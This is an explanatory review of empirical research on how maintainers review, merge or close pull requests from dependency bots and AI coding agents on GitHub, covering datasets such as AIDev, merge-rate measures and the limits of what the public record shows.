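# What Empirical Studies of Bot and AI-Authored Pull Requests Reveal About Human Review

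## How pull requests are reviewed and what the record shows

A pull request (PR) is a proposed set of changes to a software project's code, most often opened on the hosting site GitHub. Other people can read the changes, ask questions and object before a maintainer, someone with the right to merge changes into the project, either merges or closes the PR. This process is called code review, and most large open-source projects count it among their main safeguards.

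Rule-based bots have opened PRs for years. The best known, Dependabot, proposes newer versions of the libraries a project uses. Since late 2024, AI coding agents have opened PRs too. These agents are language models that run in a loop with tools. An agent receives a task in ordinary language, searches and edits the project's files, runs the tests and submits the result. Researchers have mostly studied OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot agent, Devin, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code.

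Open-source pull requests are public, so anyone can look up who commented on a change, who approved it and how long the decision took. Researchers have collected these records in bulk to study whether people still check code that a machine wrote. What they can learn depends on which review steps GitHub logs and whether the agent's work is labeled as such.

### From opening to decision

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) shows an ordinary case. Someone assigned an issue (a written bug report or request) to Copilot, which wrote a patch and opened a PR with a detailed description. A human reviewer left feedback, and Copilot responded with another commit and a reply.

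A pull request's page shows the diff, the lines that the change adds and removes. Continuous integration (CI), the project's automatic builds and tests, usually runs next. On Copilot's pull requests, however, these runs wait by default until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows", because a run can have access to the project's secrets, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. GitHub asks people to inspect the change before they click. A researcher can infer from a finished CI run on such a pull request that somebody clicked the button or that the project turned off the approval requirement, but not that anyone read the code.

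Anyone with read access may then review the change, and GitHub's *Pull request reviews* defines three decisions a reviewer can submit. "Comment" leaves general feedback without approving the change or requesting others. "Approve" signals that the change is ready to merge. "Request changes" flags problems that the author should address before the merge. Administrators can require approvals before a merge. If they don't, a maintainer can merge without any review.

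If the reviewer wants something different, the author pushes new commits and the round repeats. With Copilot, the reviewer asks for the revision by writing @copilot in a comment. These comments are awkward evidence of review because some assess the code, while others are steering comments, which only tell the agent what to do next ("now do the same for the settings page"). Since August 2025, Copilot has acted only on comments that mention it by name and come from someone with write access. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) presents this change as a way to leave notes without the agent taking them for commands. The mention is a rough marker of which comments are meant for the agent, and older records lack it.

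Finally a maintainer merges the PR or closes it. GitHub logs who did so and when, and does not ask for a reason.

GitHub offers an AI reviewer, Copilot code review, which it used to restrict to "Comment" reviews. Administrators can now let its approvals count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, but in data from September 2026 onwards, an approval no longer necessarily means that a person reviewed the pull request.

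The larger gap is in work that GitHub doesn't record. A maintainer who reads every line of a diff and merges it without comment leaves the same record as one who merges it unread. GitHub also has no record of the hour a developer spends correcting an agent's work before any PR exists. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) call this problem partial observability, meaning that the repository holds the agent's final output but usually neither the prompt nor any sign of how closely someone supervised the work. They also note that Copilot tends to open a PR early and revise it in public, while Codex users tend to revise in private and open the PR afterwards. Codex links its PRs to a full log of the session, but outsiders cannot open it. An empty comment thread on a Codex PR could therefore mean either that nobody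 reviewed the work or that someone reviewed it before the PR was opened.

### Review before coding agents

Agent PRs should be compared with the light review that was already common before them. Rigby and Bird (2013), in *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices*, compared projects at Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD with older open-source projects and with formal inspections at Lucent in the 1990s. Very different organisations had adopted the same light routine, in which a few reviewers, working at different times through a web tool or mailing list, looked at a change before it entered the shared code. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) cites their work for a review time of about 24 hours. In open source, *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* found that experts commented on small changes in their own area.

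Code review serves purposes beyond finding bugs. For *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. Developers said their main reason for reviewing was to find defects, but the reviews dealt less with defects than expected. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept the team aware of changes and turned up alternative solutions. Rigby and Bird found that reviewing increased the number of files a developer knew about by 66% to 150%, depending on the project.

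Rigby and Bird left out Microsoft reviews that had no comments or sign-offs, and for Android and Chromium OS they kept only reviews with a comment from a human other than the author. Their classic account of human review therefore covers only reviews with recorded activity, so comparisons with agents cannot use it as a baseline for how often people used to accept a colleague's change without scrutiny.

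### Telling bots, agents and people apart

Bot PRs, which rule-based programs open, are easy to identify because these programs normally use fixed accounts. Researchers keep lists of these accounts, but the lists miss any account that nobody has added. *Agentic Much?* (2026) uses one such list to filter out Dependabot and similar bots, along with nearly 200 rules that detect 63 coding agents by author names, files, branch names and labels.

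Some agents, including Devin and Copilot, also open PRs from their own accounts. These PRs are easy to find, but counts of their reviews can mislead. If a developer gives Copilot a task and then approves the result, the record shows an author and a different reviewer, which looks like independent review. It isn't independent if that means review by someone who neither wrote the change nor set the agent to work. GitHub makes the same distinction. Where a project requires approvals, the requester's approval of a Copilot PR does not count, and another person must approve it. If the same developer had used an agent that submits under the user's name, the same check would have left no review on the record.

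An agent's role is hard to identify when a person submits the code it wrote. Codex and Claude Code mostly work this way, and researchers depend on marks that the tool leaves: a branch name beginning with "codex/", a label, or a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line in the commit message. Researchers can learn little from these marks about how much of the work the agent did and how much the person did. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) excludes Codex because the label gave no systematic way to identify what Codex had contributed.

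The marks are also optional. Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor lets them switch it off (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026). Of 6,618 PRs that one widely used dataset labels as human, 5.0% contain explicit agent identifiers. *Agent or Human?*, the same 2026 paper, also describes a case where the maintainer of a media player closed a PR of 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that AI had only done autocompletion, and neither a label nor the commits could show who was right.

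For now, counts of agent PRs include only disclosed ones, because software can't reliably recognise agent code without the marks that disclose it. Horikawa and colleagues stripped those marks from millions of commits and trained detectors on what remained. In a test set where agents had signed 5.9% of commits, their best detector had a precision of 0.332, meaning that about two in three of the commits it flagged were labelled human. Some of those may have been unsigned agent work, so the true precision could be higher. Most of the signal came from wordiness. A typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one in the same repository. Among commits of similar size, one of the detectors ranked a Claude Code commit above a human one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

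Much agent work also reaches a project without any marked PR. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched commits across more than 180 million repositories and found Claude Code in 7,102 of them. A PR-based search had found it in 1,915 over the same period. They estimate that the PR search missed 79% of the adopters visible in commits. Codex showed the reverse pattern, with hundreds of thousands of PRs and almost no trace in commits. When developers commit agent code straight to the main branch, there is no PR to review, so studies of PRs do not capture that work.

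### The four measures

Merge rate is the share of PRs that maintainers merged, and it depends heavily on the denominator. The company Logicstar, which tracks PRs created since May 2025, divides by closed PRs. At one point it had counted 199,988 merged Copilot PRs out of 258,260 closed, or 77.4%. Dividing by all 320,077 PRs that Copilot had opened gives 62.5%. Excluding drafts makes an even larger difference. Robbes and colleagues cite a public tracker on which Copilot's merge rate in October 2025 was 63.2% over all PRs and 93.1% excluding drafts. A low merge rate suggests that people are rejecting or abandoning PRs, but a high one could reflect good code, strict selection before the PRs were opened, or no selection at all.

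Time to merge runs from when a pull request is opened to when it is merged, so it includes waiting as well as review. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* notes that large projects have guidelines for the wait, with Google expecting reviewers to respond within 24 working hours and the Blender project within three working days. A change that was open for a week may have had five minutes of attention. Short times are more informative because they limit how long anyone could have spent reading the change on the PR page. Nobody can read a thousand-line diff there in 30 seconds, though they may have read it earlier somewhere else.

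Review depth means how closely someone examined the change. Logs don't record it, so researchers estimate it from comments, review rounds and revisions after feedback. These counts mix human remarks with bot remarks, and assessments with steering comments, and they score a careful reviewer who leaves no comment as zero. Choices about which PRs to include can also hide the cases that matter for oversight. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) began with 11,048 closed agent PRs, removed 1,249 that had no human comment, and called the remaining 9,799 human-reviewed. That is reasonable for a study of reviewers' reasons, but it removes every PR that a maintainer merged or closed without any human comment.

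A silent rejection is a PR that someone closed without merging it or recording why. It is weak evidence of oversight. A person did decline the change, but the record doesn't show whether they found a bug, preferred another attempt at the same task, or were clearing out old experiments.

### The AIDev dataset

Most studies of agent PRs use a single collection, AIDev. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 PRs gathered up to 22 June 2025. By the cutoff of 1 August, it had grown to 932,791 PRs from 116,211 repositories. For most of these, AIDev holds only basic data such as title, description, dates and outcome. Comments, reviews, commits and event timelines exist for a subset of 33,596 PRs from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (user bookmarks, a rough gauge of popularity). Findings about review depth therefore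 come from under 4% of the collection. The subset contains only 28,875 review verdicts, so at least 14% of its PRs have none.

For each agent, the table shows the search that Li and colleagues used, the full-set counts from Khosravani and Mockus, and the subset counts from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

| Agent | What the search looked for | Full set | Detailed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
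| OpenAI Codex | branch name beginning "codex/" | 814,522 | 21,799 |
| GitHub Copilot | branch name beginning "copilot/", plus the agent's account | 50,447 | 4,970 |
| Cursor | branch name beginning "cursor/" | 32,941 | 1,541 |
| Devin | the agent's own account | 29,744 | 4,827 |
| Claude Code | the text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 5,137 | 459 |

Codex accounts for 87% of the full set and 65% of the subset, so an average over all agents mostly reflects Codex. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows how misleading such an average can be. In a later release of 71,677 PRs, half of them from Codex, 55.6% of PRs with a co-author line were merged, against 77.5% of the rest, counting open PRs as unmerged. Without Codex, the gap reversed, and PRs with the line led by 23.7 percentage points. Codex has a high merge rate and rarely adds the line, which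 raises the overall rate for PRs without it. Yu and colleagues warn that names in commit data don't measure human effort, so neither result should be read as the effect of human involvement.

The sample is also shaped by selection. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) points out that a repository enters AIDev because somebody used a recognised agent there. The dataset leaves out code that Copilot only suggested inside an editor, as well as private company repositories. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) adds that early users of agents probably differ from later ones. The star threshold removes abandoned and single-author repositories, which *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) considers a benefit. For studying oversight, however, it is a drawback. A project with one developer has no second person to review anything, so the subset probably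 makes review look more common than it is across all agent PRs.

Evidence comparing agent PRs with human PRs is more limited than it appears from the headline numbers. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) used AIDev's 6,618 human PRs but had to fetch their commit details separately. *VeeReview* (2026) sampled 3,760 agent PRs and looked for human PRs from the same repositories, but found no eligible match for 2,194 of them.

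AIDev's main release is also dated. Its agents are from December 2024 to July 2025, well behind those in use at the end of 2026. Newer releases exist, and Horikawa and colleagues used one that runs to March 2026, but most published findings come from the older data. The mix of tools has changed too. The main release has 5,137 PRs from Claude Code in total, while Amplifying, a site that tracks agent activity, estimated that Claude Code opened about 71,000 per weekday between May and August 2026, roughly three times as many as Codex.

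## Observational studies of dependency bots

Most software relies on third-party libraries that keep changing. A project that never upgrades them misses bug fixes and keeps known security holes, but upgrading is tedious and sometimes breaks things. Dependency bots automate the routine part by watching for new versions and opening PRs to adopt them.

GitHub's Dependabot offers two services. For version updates, a project adds a configuration file, and Dependabot then checks daily, weekly or monthly for new releases of the project's libraries. For security updates, it checks the versions in use against GitHub's database of known vulnerabilities and proposes upgrading any vulnerable library to a version without the flaw. Both services open a small PR that raises a version number, usually with release notes attached. The PR may also show a compatibility score, the percentage of CI runs that passed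 when other projects made the same upgrade. Renovate, the main alternative, works similarly but has more settings.

Dependency PRs are useful for studying review because they are nearly all alike, nobody argues for them in the comments, and many projects receive the same update. Ordinary PRs differ in size and purpose, and their authors differ in reputation and persistence. If two projects treat the same dependency update differently, the reason probably lies in the projects.

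The diff for a version bump contains almost nothing to read, because the code that will change the project's behavior is in the library, outside the PR. A maintainer who wants to check that code has to read the release notes, look through the library's own changes or run tests. In *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, He, He and colleagues (2022) found that Dependabot failed to provide release notes for 24.8% of PRs. A maintainer who merges a version bump after glancing at the diff still skips much less of the diff than one who does the same with 500 lines of new code from an agent.

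### How often projects merge the updates, and how fast

In *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017) found that maintainers ignored most PRs from Greenkeeper, a JavaScript dependency bot that shut down in 2020. They compared 2,578 projects that used Greenkeeper with 3,619 that only displayed a badge when their libraries were out of date and 1,273 that used neither. Greenkeeper projects upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects with neither tool, and badge projects 1.4 times as often. The projects had chosen their own tools, so part of that difference may reflect which teams wanted a bot.

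Maintainers merged only about a third of Greenkeeper's PRs, counting those still open as unmerged. They merged 32% where the CI service Travis had built the change and 27% where it had not. About 24% of the PRs failed their builds, and maintainers merged 2% of those. This implies that even among PRs that passed, they merged only roughly 40%.

He et al. found that projects were much more receptive to Dependabot. They collected 540,665 of its PRs, opened before mid-February 2022 in 1,823 projects. Each project had at least 10 stars, regular commits and at least 10 merged Dependabot PRs. The last condition excludes projects that tried the bot but merged few of its PRs, so the results describe teams that had already accepted it. The merge rates below are based on all PRs in each group, including any still open.

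| Type of update | PRs | Merge rate | Median time to first human response | Median time to merge | Median time to close unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular version update | 502,752 | 70.1% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Security update, project has a Dependabot configuration file | 13,406 | 73.7% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 5 days |
| Security update, no such file at the time | 23,907 | 76.0% | 12 hours | 18 hours | 5.7 days |

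He et al. counted any visible human action as a response, even adding a label. For projects with a configuration file, the median times to response and to merge are almost the same, so in many cases the merge was probably the first visible human action. The record doesn't show whether the person who merged had read the release notes.

Maintainers merged a larger share of the security updates but took longer over them on average, even though 73% of the developers in the accompanying survey said they gave such updates priority. He et al. suggest that some vulnerabilities didn't matter to the projects, for example when the affected library was only a development tool.

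They also asked whether Dependabot keeps projects up to date, using a regression discontinuity design. This method looks for a sudden jump at the moment something changes, over and above any existing trend. The outcome was technical lag, the average number of days by which a project's libraries trailed their latest versions. For 613 JavaScript projects, the researchers measured it every 15 days from 90 days before adoption to 90 days after, and fitted this model:

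lag = α + β · time + γ · adopted + θ · time since adoption + error

Here "adopted" is 0 before the project turned on Dependabot and 1 afterwards, so γ measures the immediate change at adoption. The estimate was a drop of 31.2 days (p < 0.001), and neither trend term was statistically distinguishable from zero. Average lag fell from 49 days at adoption to 25 days three months later, and the median fell from 14 days to about 4.

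Dependabot may not account for the whole drop in lag. A team that installs a dependency bot may also clean up its libraries in the same week, and the sample excluded projects that stopped using the bot within 90 days. More importantly for the question of review, lag measures only whether updates were merged, so merging every PR blindly would reduce it just as well as careful checking would.

Outside such committed projects, bot PRs seem to have waited longer. He and colleagues cite a comparison by Wyrich and colleagues (2021) that used GHTorrent, a large archive of GitHub activity. It found that projects merged a smaller share of bot PRs than of human ones, and took longer to interact with them and to merge them. Six of the seven most active bots were dependency bots, led by Dependabot with about 3 million PRs, so the comparison is largely about dependency updates. It suggests that projects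 usually neglected bot PRs, and that only teams that had decided they wanted the updates approved them quickly.

### Superseded pull requests

An unmerged bot PR is often not evidence that a maintainer rejected the update. If Dependabot proposes version 2.1 of a library and version 2.2 comes out before a maintainer gets to the PR, Dependabot closes it and opens another. The first PR then looks like a rejection in the data.

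Alfadel, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, studied 15,243 security PRs opened in 2,904 JavaScript projects between June 2017 and April 2020. Projects had merged 65.4% of the 13,003 PRs that were no longer open, typically within a day, or 55.8% of all the PRs. One researcher read the discussions on 4,440 of the closed PRs to find out why each had not been merged, and a second independently checked 354 of them, with near-perfect agreement.

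In 50.8% of cases, a newer PR had replaced the old one. In another 30.1%, somebody had already upgraded the library by hand, so the project wanted the update but didn't use the PR. The project had removed the library in 6.6% of cases, and a conflict with another library blocked the upgrade in 6.4%. Failed tests accounted for only 3.2%.

Dependabot itself closed almost all of the PRs that weren't merged. The categories in which a person closed the PR add up to just under 6% of closed PRs, or about 2% of all decided PRs. Excluding the PRs that Dependabot closed raises the merge rate from 65% to about 97%. He et al. saw the same pattern in a very small check of their own, in which Dependabot had closed nine of ten unmerged PRs that people had interacted with.

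The 97% figure doesn't show that maintainers approved of nearly every update, though. A maintainer who distrusts an update can leave the PR alone until the next release replaces it, and this looks the same as never having noticed it. The correction does show that a low merge rate for a bot isn't evidence that people examined its work and rejected it. The silent rejection of agent PRs raises a similar difficulty, except that a person has usually closed those PRs.

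### Two bots in one community

Supersession may also help explain a puzzle in more recent data. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (Alam, Roy and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 35,411 PRs from nf-core, a community that maintains shared software for analyzing biological data. The same researchers' *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) analyzed 49,770 PRs from Galaxy, a web platform for scientific analysis. Both papers include open PRs when calculating merge rates.

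| Community | Author of the PR | Merge rate | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| nf-core | Humans | 96.9% | 9 hours |
| nf-core | Renovate | 98.5% | 10 hours |
| nf-core | Dependabot | 72.1% | 13 hours |
| nf-core | Other bots | 51.9% | 5 days |
| Galaxy | Humans | 88.7% | 7 hours |
| Galaxy | Dependabot | 68.6% | 8 hours |
| Galaxy | Other bots | 63.7% | 8 hours |

Within nf-core, two bots that both raise version numbers differ by 26 percentage points. Alam and colleagues explain this briefly, saying that Renovate's updates seem to fit the community's review and testing routines, while changes from other bots more often need manual work, become obsolete or are closed.

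The gap in merge rates between Renovate and Dependabot remained in a statistical model that controlled for the repository and the target branch. Other things equal, a PR from Renovate had 6.6 times the odds of merging, and a PR from Dependabot had 0.27 times the odds. The whole gap therefore can't easily be explained by the possibility that the bots were used in different repositories, some of which merge PRs more readily than others. However, the model did not compare the two bots on identical updates, so Renovate may still have had the easier ones.

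I think the difference in merge rates between Renovate and Dependabot is more likely to come from how each bot manages its PRs than from how much maintainers trust it. When a newer minor version appears, Renovate usually updates its open PR, whereas Dependabot closes its PR and opens a new one. If a library has three releases before a maintainer merges the latest update, Renovate has one merged PR out of one and Dependabot has one out of three. Renovate can also group several updates into one PR, which Dependabot could not do when He and colleagues studied it.

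Among decided PRs in nf-core, 22.8% of Dependabot's closed without a merge, against 1.6% of Renovate's. Closures not made by people could account for this gap. If people closed as small a fraction of the unmerged Dependabot PRs as in the sample that Alfadel and colleagues examined, they would have rejected about 1.3% of Dependabot's PRs, close to Renovate's total. This rough estimate uses a proportion from older JavaScript projects, so it shows only that the explanation is plausible. Confirming it would require checking who closed the nf-core PRs.

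*Dependency management bots in open-source systems* found similar proportions of merged PRs for five bots across 93 projects, which is some evidence against a general ranking of the bots. How a community sets up a bot may matter more than which one it picks.

### Notification overload

Dependency bots can produce more PRs than developers want to handle. The median project in He and colleagues' sample had received 204 from Dependabot in under two years. Some libraries publish several releases in a row to fix small mistakes, and Greenkeeper users told Mirhosseini and Parnin that each burst could bring three to five PRs. In interviews for *Don't Disturb Me* (2021), noise was the most recurrent and central problem that developers raised about bots on pull requests.

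He and colleagues asked survey respondents whether Dependabot often opened more PRs than they could handle, and 31% agreed while 47% disagreed. But projects tended to reduce the bot's activity over time. Of the changes they made to the cap on open PRs more than 90 days after adoption, 62.5% lowered it. Other changes made the bot check for updates less often or ignore certain libraries.

Some gave up on Dependabot altogether. He and colleagues confirmed that 206 of the 1,823 projects (11.3%) had dropped it, although a single organization accounted for 26 of them in one month. Only 27 recorded why, sometimes with more than one reason:

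- nine complained of too many notifications
- seven wanted related updates grouped together
- seven had trouble with their package manager, the tool that installs libraries
- five couldn't configure it as they wished
- three missed automatic merging, and another three objected to the amount of CI time it used

Most of these teams still wanted automation. About two thirds of the 206 moved to another bot or built their own routine, including 122 that chose Renovate.

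Overload makes merge rates hard to interpret because it can push them in either direction. Some overloaded maintainers may stop reading the PRs, which lowers the merge rate as newer PRs replace the old ones. Others may merge every PR that passes its tests without looking closely at the update, which raises the rate.

Shared responsibility can weaken review. *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (2020) followed a team for 41 days while a bot proposed small code clean-ups. The team accepted 10 of its 14 PRs and rejected none, but few people felt responsible for reviewing them. Those who did review them mainly looked for logical errors, since they knew that the bot could not take the original code's purpose into account. The study is very small, but it shows reviewers adjusting what they checked to suit the author, which comment counts would not show.

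### Automatic merging

Some projects merge updates automatically, without a person deciding on each PR. Somebody sets a rule in advance, typically that an update may be merged if CI passes, and software merges each PR that meets it. An early version of Dependabot had this feature, off by default. In a model by Alfadel and colleagues, PRs had about 3.7 times the odds of being merged within four days when the feature was on.

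GitHub left out automatic merging when it built Dependabot into its own site, because a malicious release could spread through many projects without any maintainer seeing it. Users worked around this with third-party tools, which merged 8.17% of the PRs in He and colleagues' data. Of the 84 survey respondents whose feature requests the researchers categorized, 19 asked for automatic merging. Some of them knew the risk and still wanted it. One pointed out that merging such PRs by hand was already basically the same thing.

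PRs with automatic merging turned on are nearly always merged. In nf-core, 99.5% of them were, and Alam and colleagues estimated that in Galaxy the setting multiplied the odds of merging by 154. I wouldn't read much into either number, because turning the setting on is already a decision to merge if the tests pass, which makes a high merge rate close to guaranteed. On GitHub, a person can also turn it on for a single PR after reading it. So we can't tell from the speed and success of these merges whether a person reviewed the update carefully, a sensible rule covered it, or neither.

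### Careless merging or reasonable reliance on tests?

Maintainers who want the updates that dependency bots propose often merge them within hours and leave little trace of review. They may be approving the updates carelessly, or they may be reasonably relying on CI instead of reading the change, because they learn more from running the project's tests against the new library version than from looking at a changed version number.

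The best evidence for carelessness is that an update's risk seems to have little influence on how quickly it is merged. Alfadel and colleagues modeled which merged security PRs had been merged within four days. They found no detectable effect from the vulnerability's severity, the number of changed lines, or whether the update was a small patch or a major version, which by convention may break existing code. The strongest predictor was the project's past acceptance of such PRs. This pattern looks more like habit or policy than a fresh assessment of each change. However, the model covered only merged PRs, so it can't show whether maintainers left the riskiest updates unmerged.

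Tests also miss some faulty upgrades. Mirhosseini and Parnin found that projects using Greenkeeper reversed upgrades more often than the others, typically after two or three days. One developer described an email library upgrade that broke the built-in settings for services such as Gmail, a part of the program that people rarely used. In He and colleagues' data, only 71.1% of the PRs had a CI result, so maintainers had no recorded test run to rely on for the rest.

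Maintainers do respond to signs of breakage. He et al. found that projects merged only 30% of PRs with a compatibility score below 80%, compared with 80% of those with a perfect score. Only 3.4% of PRs had a score, and many developers had never noticed the feature, so seeing the score probably didn't cause the difference. More likely, maintainers merged fewer low-scoring PRs because updates that broke other projects' tests also broke their own.

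Their survey is consistent with this reading of the merge data. About 85% of respondents said they responded quickly when an update was safe to merge, and many handled the rest by hand. One wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests". However, only 131 of the 1,226 developers who received the survey answered, and people seldom report their own carelessness.

Fast merging also does not by itself suggest careless review of bot PRs. In Galaxy, the median Dependabot PR took 8 hours to merge and the median human PR took 7, so if merging within hours is a sign of carelessness, the same applies to how maintainers review their colleagues' work.

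For projects with good tests, I find the second reading more convincing, because reading a one-line diff more slowly would achieve very little and maintainers tend to stop when something visibly fails. This reasoning doesn't extend to malicious releases, since harmful code can leave every test passing. One respondent, who merged about 60 updates a day, admitted not knowing whether attackers had published some of them and wanted a central authority to check releases instead. For projects with poor tests or none, the studies give little reason for confidence.

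Better evidence would come from following one library update across the many projects that received it. If maintainers rely on CI instead of reading the changes, they should merge the update more slowly or less often in projects without a CI result, and be more cautious in projects with weak tests than in those with thorough ones. The closest available figures are the Greenkeeper merge rates of 32% with a build and 27% without, and that small gap doesn't favor the CI explanation. But the two rates come from different projects and updates, at a time when most maintainers weren't merging these PRs anyway.

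Researchers could also compare what happened after quick and slow merges of the same update. If the quick merges led to no more reversals or breakages, once test quality was taken into account, reading before merging would seem to have added little. The most informative cases would be updates whose release notes warn of a problem that the project's tests can't detect, because the warning gives maintainers who read the notes a reason to hold off on merging that those who rely only on CI don't have.

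## Merge rates and decision times of agent pull requests

Agent PRs usually contain new code, while dependency updates give maintainers almost nothing to read, so decisions to merge or close agent PRs could reveal more about how people judge a machine's work. Most studies of these decisions use AIDev's detailed subset, which covers projects with more than 100 stars. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that projects had merged 71.5% of the subset's 33,596 agent PRs, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open when the data ended.

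The 71.5% counts every open PR as unmerged. Excluding them gives 71.5 / (71.5 + 21.6), or 76.8%. The eventual rate must lie between 71.5%, if none of the open PRs are merged, and 78.4%, if all of them are. Some of the open PRs were very new. Russo (2026) notes in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that the last closure in the data came less than four hours after the last PR opened.

The choice of projects affects the merge rate more than the treatment of open PRs does. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* kept only projects with at least 500 stars. Those projects merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed agent PRs (61.3%), 15.5 points below the 76.8% for the whole subset.

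Merge rates also differ widely by agent. If open PRs count as unmerged, projects merged 82.6% of Codex's PRs, 53.8% of Devin's and 43.0% of Copilot's. Task-level figures in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) imply rates of about 65% for Cursor and 59% for Claude Code. Codex supplied 65% of the PRs in the subset, and without its PRs the pooled rate would drop from 71.5% to about 51%.

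Decision times differed even more. The median time from opening a PR to merging or closing it was under 1 hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. The means were much higher (19 hours for Codex and more than 80 for the other two) because some PRs stayed open for weeks.

### Checking the work before the pull request exists

These figures look like a ranking of the agents, but the tools open their PRs at different stages of the work.

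At its launch in May 2025, OpenAI's Codex coding agent worked on each task in an isolated copy of the project, typically for 1 to 30 minutes. The user could then review the result, ask for revisions, open a PR or move the changes straight into their own files, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*. Every's early hands-on account, *Vibe Check Codex OpenAI's New Coding Agent*, describes a summary, a diff and a button that submitted the changes as a PR, so a user who disliked the diff could choose not to submit it.

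GitHub explained at the time that Copilot's agent, launched the same month, pushed commits to a draft PR while it was still working. In September 2025, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025) described the same order, with the agent opening a draft, making changes in the background and then requesting a review. Because the PR is opened before the work is finished, Copilot's failures tend to be publicly visible.

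Developers run Cursor and Claude Code directly, such as from an editor or a terminal, and can look at the changes there before opening a pull request. They assign tasks to Devin through Slack or a web interface, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Two agents each attempt 100 tasks and produce 60 usable changes. The first agent's users review the results privately, discard 30 of the 40 bad ones and submit the remaining 70. If projects merge only the usable changes, its merge rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%. The second agent opens a PR for every task, so its merge rate is 60%. The first agent's PRs would probably also merge faster, because its users did much of the checking before opening them.

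Nobody has measured how many Codex results users discard, since those sessions leave no public trace. Copilot's PRs provide some evidence. In the newer AIDev release that Yu and colleagues studied, about a tenth of Copilot's PRs had no co-author line, and projects merged only 13.2% of these, compared with 55.1% of the rest. Most of the PRs without the line were drafts with a single commit, which suggests that somebody dropped the task early. With Codex, the same tasks might never have become PRs. But removing all of these PRs would raise Copilot's merge rate only from 50.8% to 55.1%, so early abandonment explains only a small part of its gap with Codex.

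Two other studies compared the agents in ways that narrow Codex's lead. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, kept 7,156 closed PRs from projects with permissive licenses, each reviewed or commented on by someone other than its creator. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected 9,428 closed agent PRs from popular Python projects up to November 2025. They also estimated each agent's chance of a merge in a typical project, using a model that accounts for some projects merging PRs more readily than others.

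| Agent | AIDev subset, all PRs | Closed PRs with a review or comment (Pinna and colleagues) | Closed PRs in Python projects (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) | Same, adjusted for project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | about 65% | 74.5% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | about 59% | 71.9% | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% | 37.8% | 43.0% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 59.6% |

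Codex's merge-rate lead over Copilot shrinks from 40 points to 10 in the sample of PRs with a review or comment. Part of this comes from dropping open PRs, of which Copilot had an unusually large share. The filter also removes more than 90% of Codex's PRs but only a little over half of Copilot's. It ignores comments by a PR's creator, which is the bot for Copilot but the developer who ran the agent for Codex, so that developer's comments count only on Copilot PRs.

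Claude Code moves ahead of Codex after adjusting for the project, although chance could explain the difference (p = 0.18). Codex's merge rate falls from 90.0% to 73.5% with this adjustment, which suggests that many of its PRs went to projects that merge nearly everything. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues take Claude Code's result as a sign of stronger performance, but it is based on 219 PRs, and their model can't account for work that developers discarded before opening a PR.

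### Task, size, project and submitter

Projects merge a larger share of agents' documentation PRs than of their feature or bug-fix PRs. The rates below come from Rahman and colleagues and count open PRs as unmerged. The rates exclude Claude Code because it had only a handful of PRs for several of these tasks.

| Task | Codex | Cursor | Devin | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 92% | 74% | 71% | 61% |
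| New features | 81% | 60% | 54% | 38% |
| Bug fixes | 82% | 68% | 43% | 42% |
| Refactoring | 80% | 65% | 57% | 48% |
| Tests | 84% | 62% | 50% | 37% |
| Performance | 68% | 46% | 35% | 27% |

Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor because merge rates in their filtered sample ranged from 55.4% for performance work to 84.0% for routine chores. In the unfiltered data, the choice of agent matters at least as much. Codex's merge rate for new features is 43 percentage points higher than Copilot's, while Copilot's rate for documentation is 23 points higher than its rate for new features.

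The mix of tasks can't explain the difference between Copilot's and Codex's merge rates. If Copilot had received Codex's mix of tasks and kept its own merge rate on each type of task, its overall rate would have been 42.6%, almost the same as its actual 43.0%.

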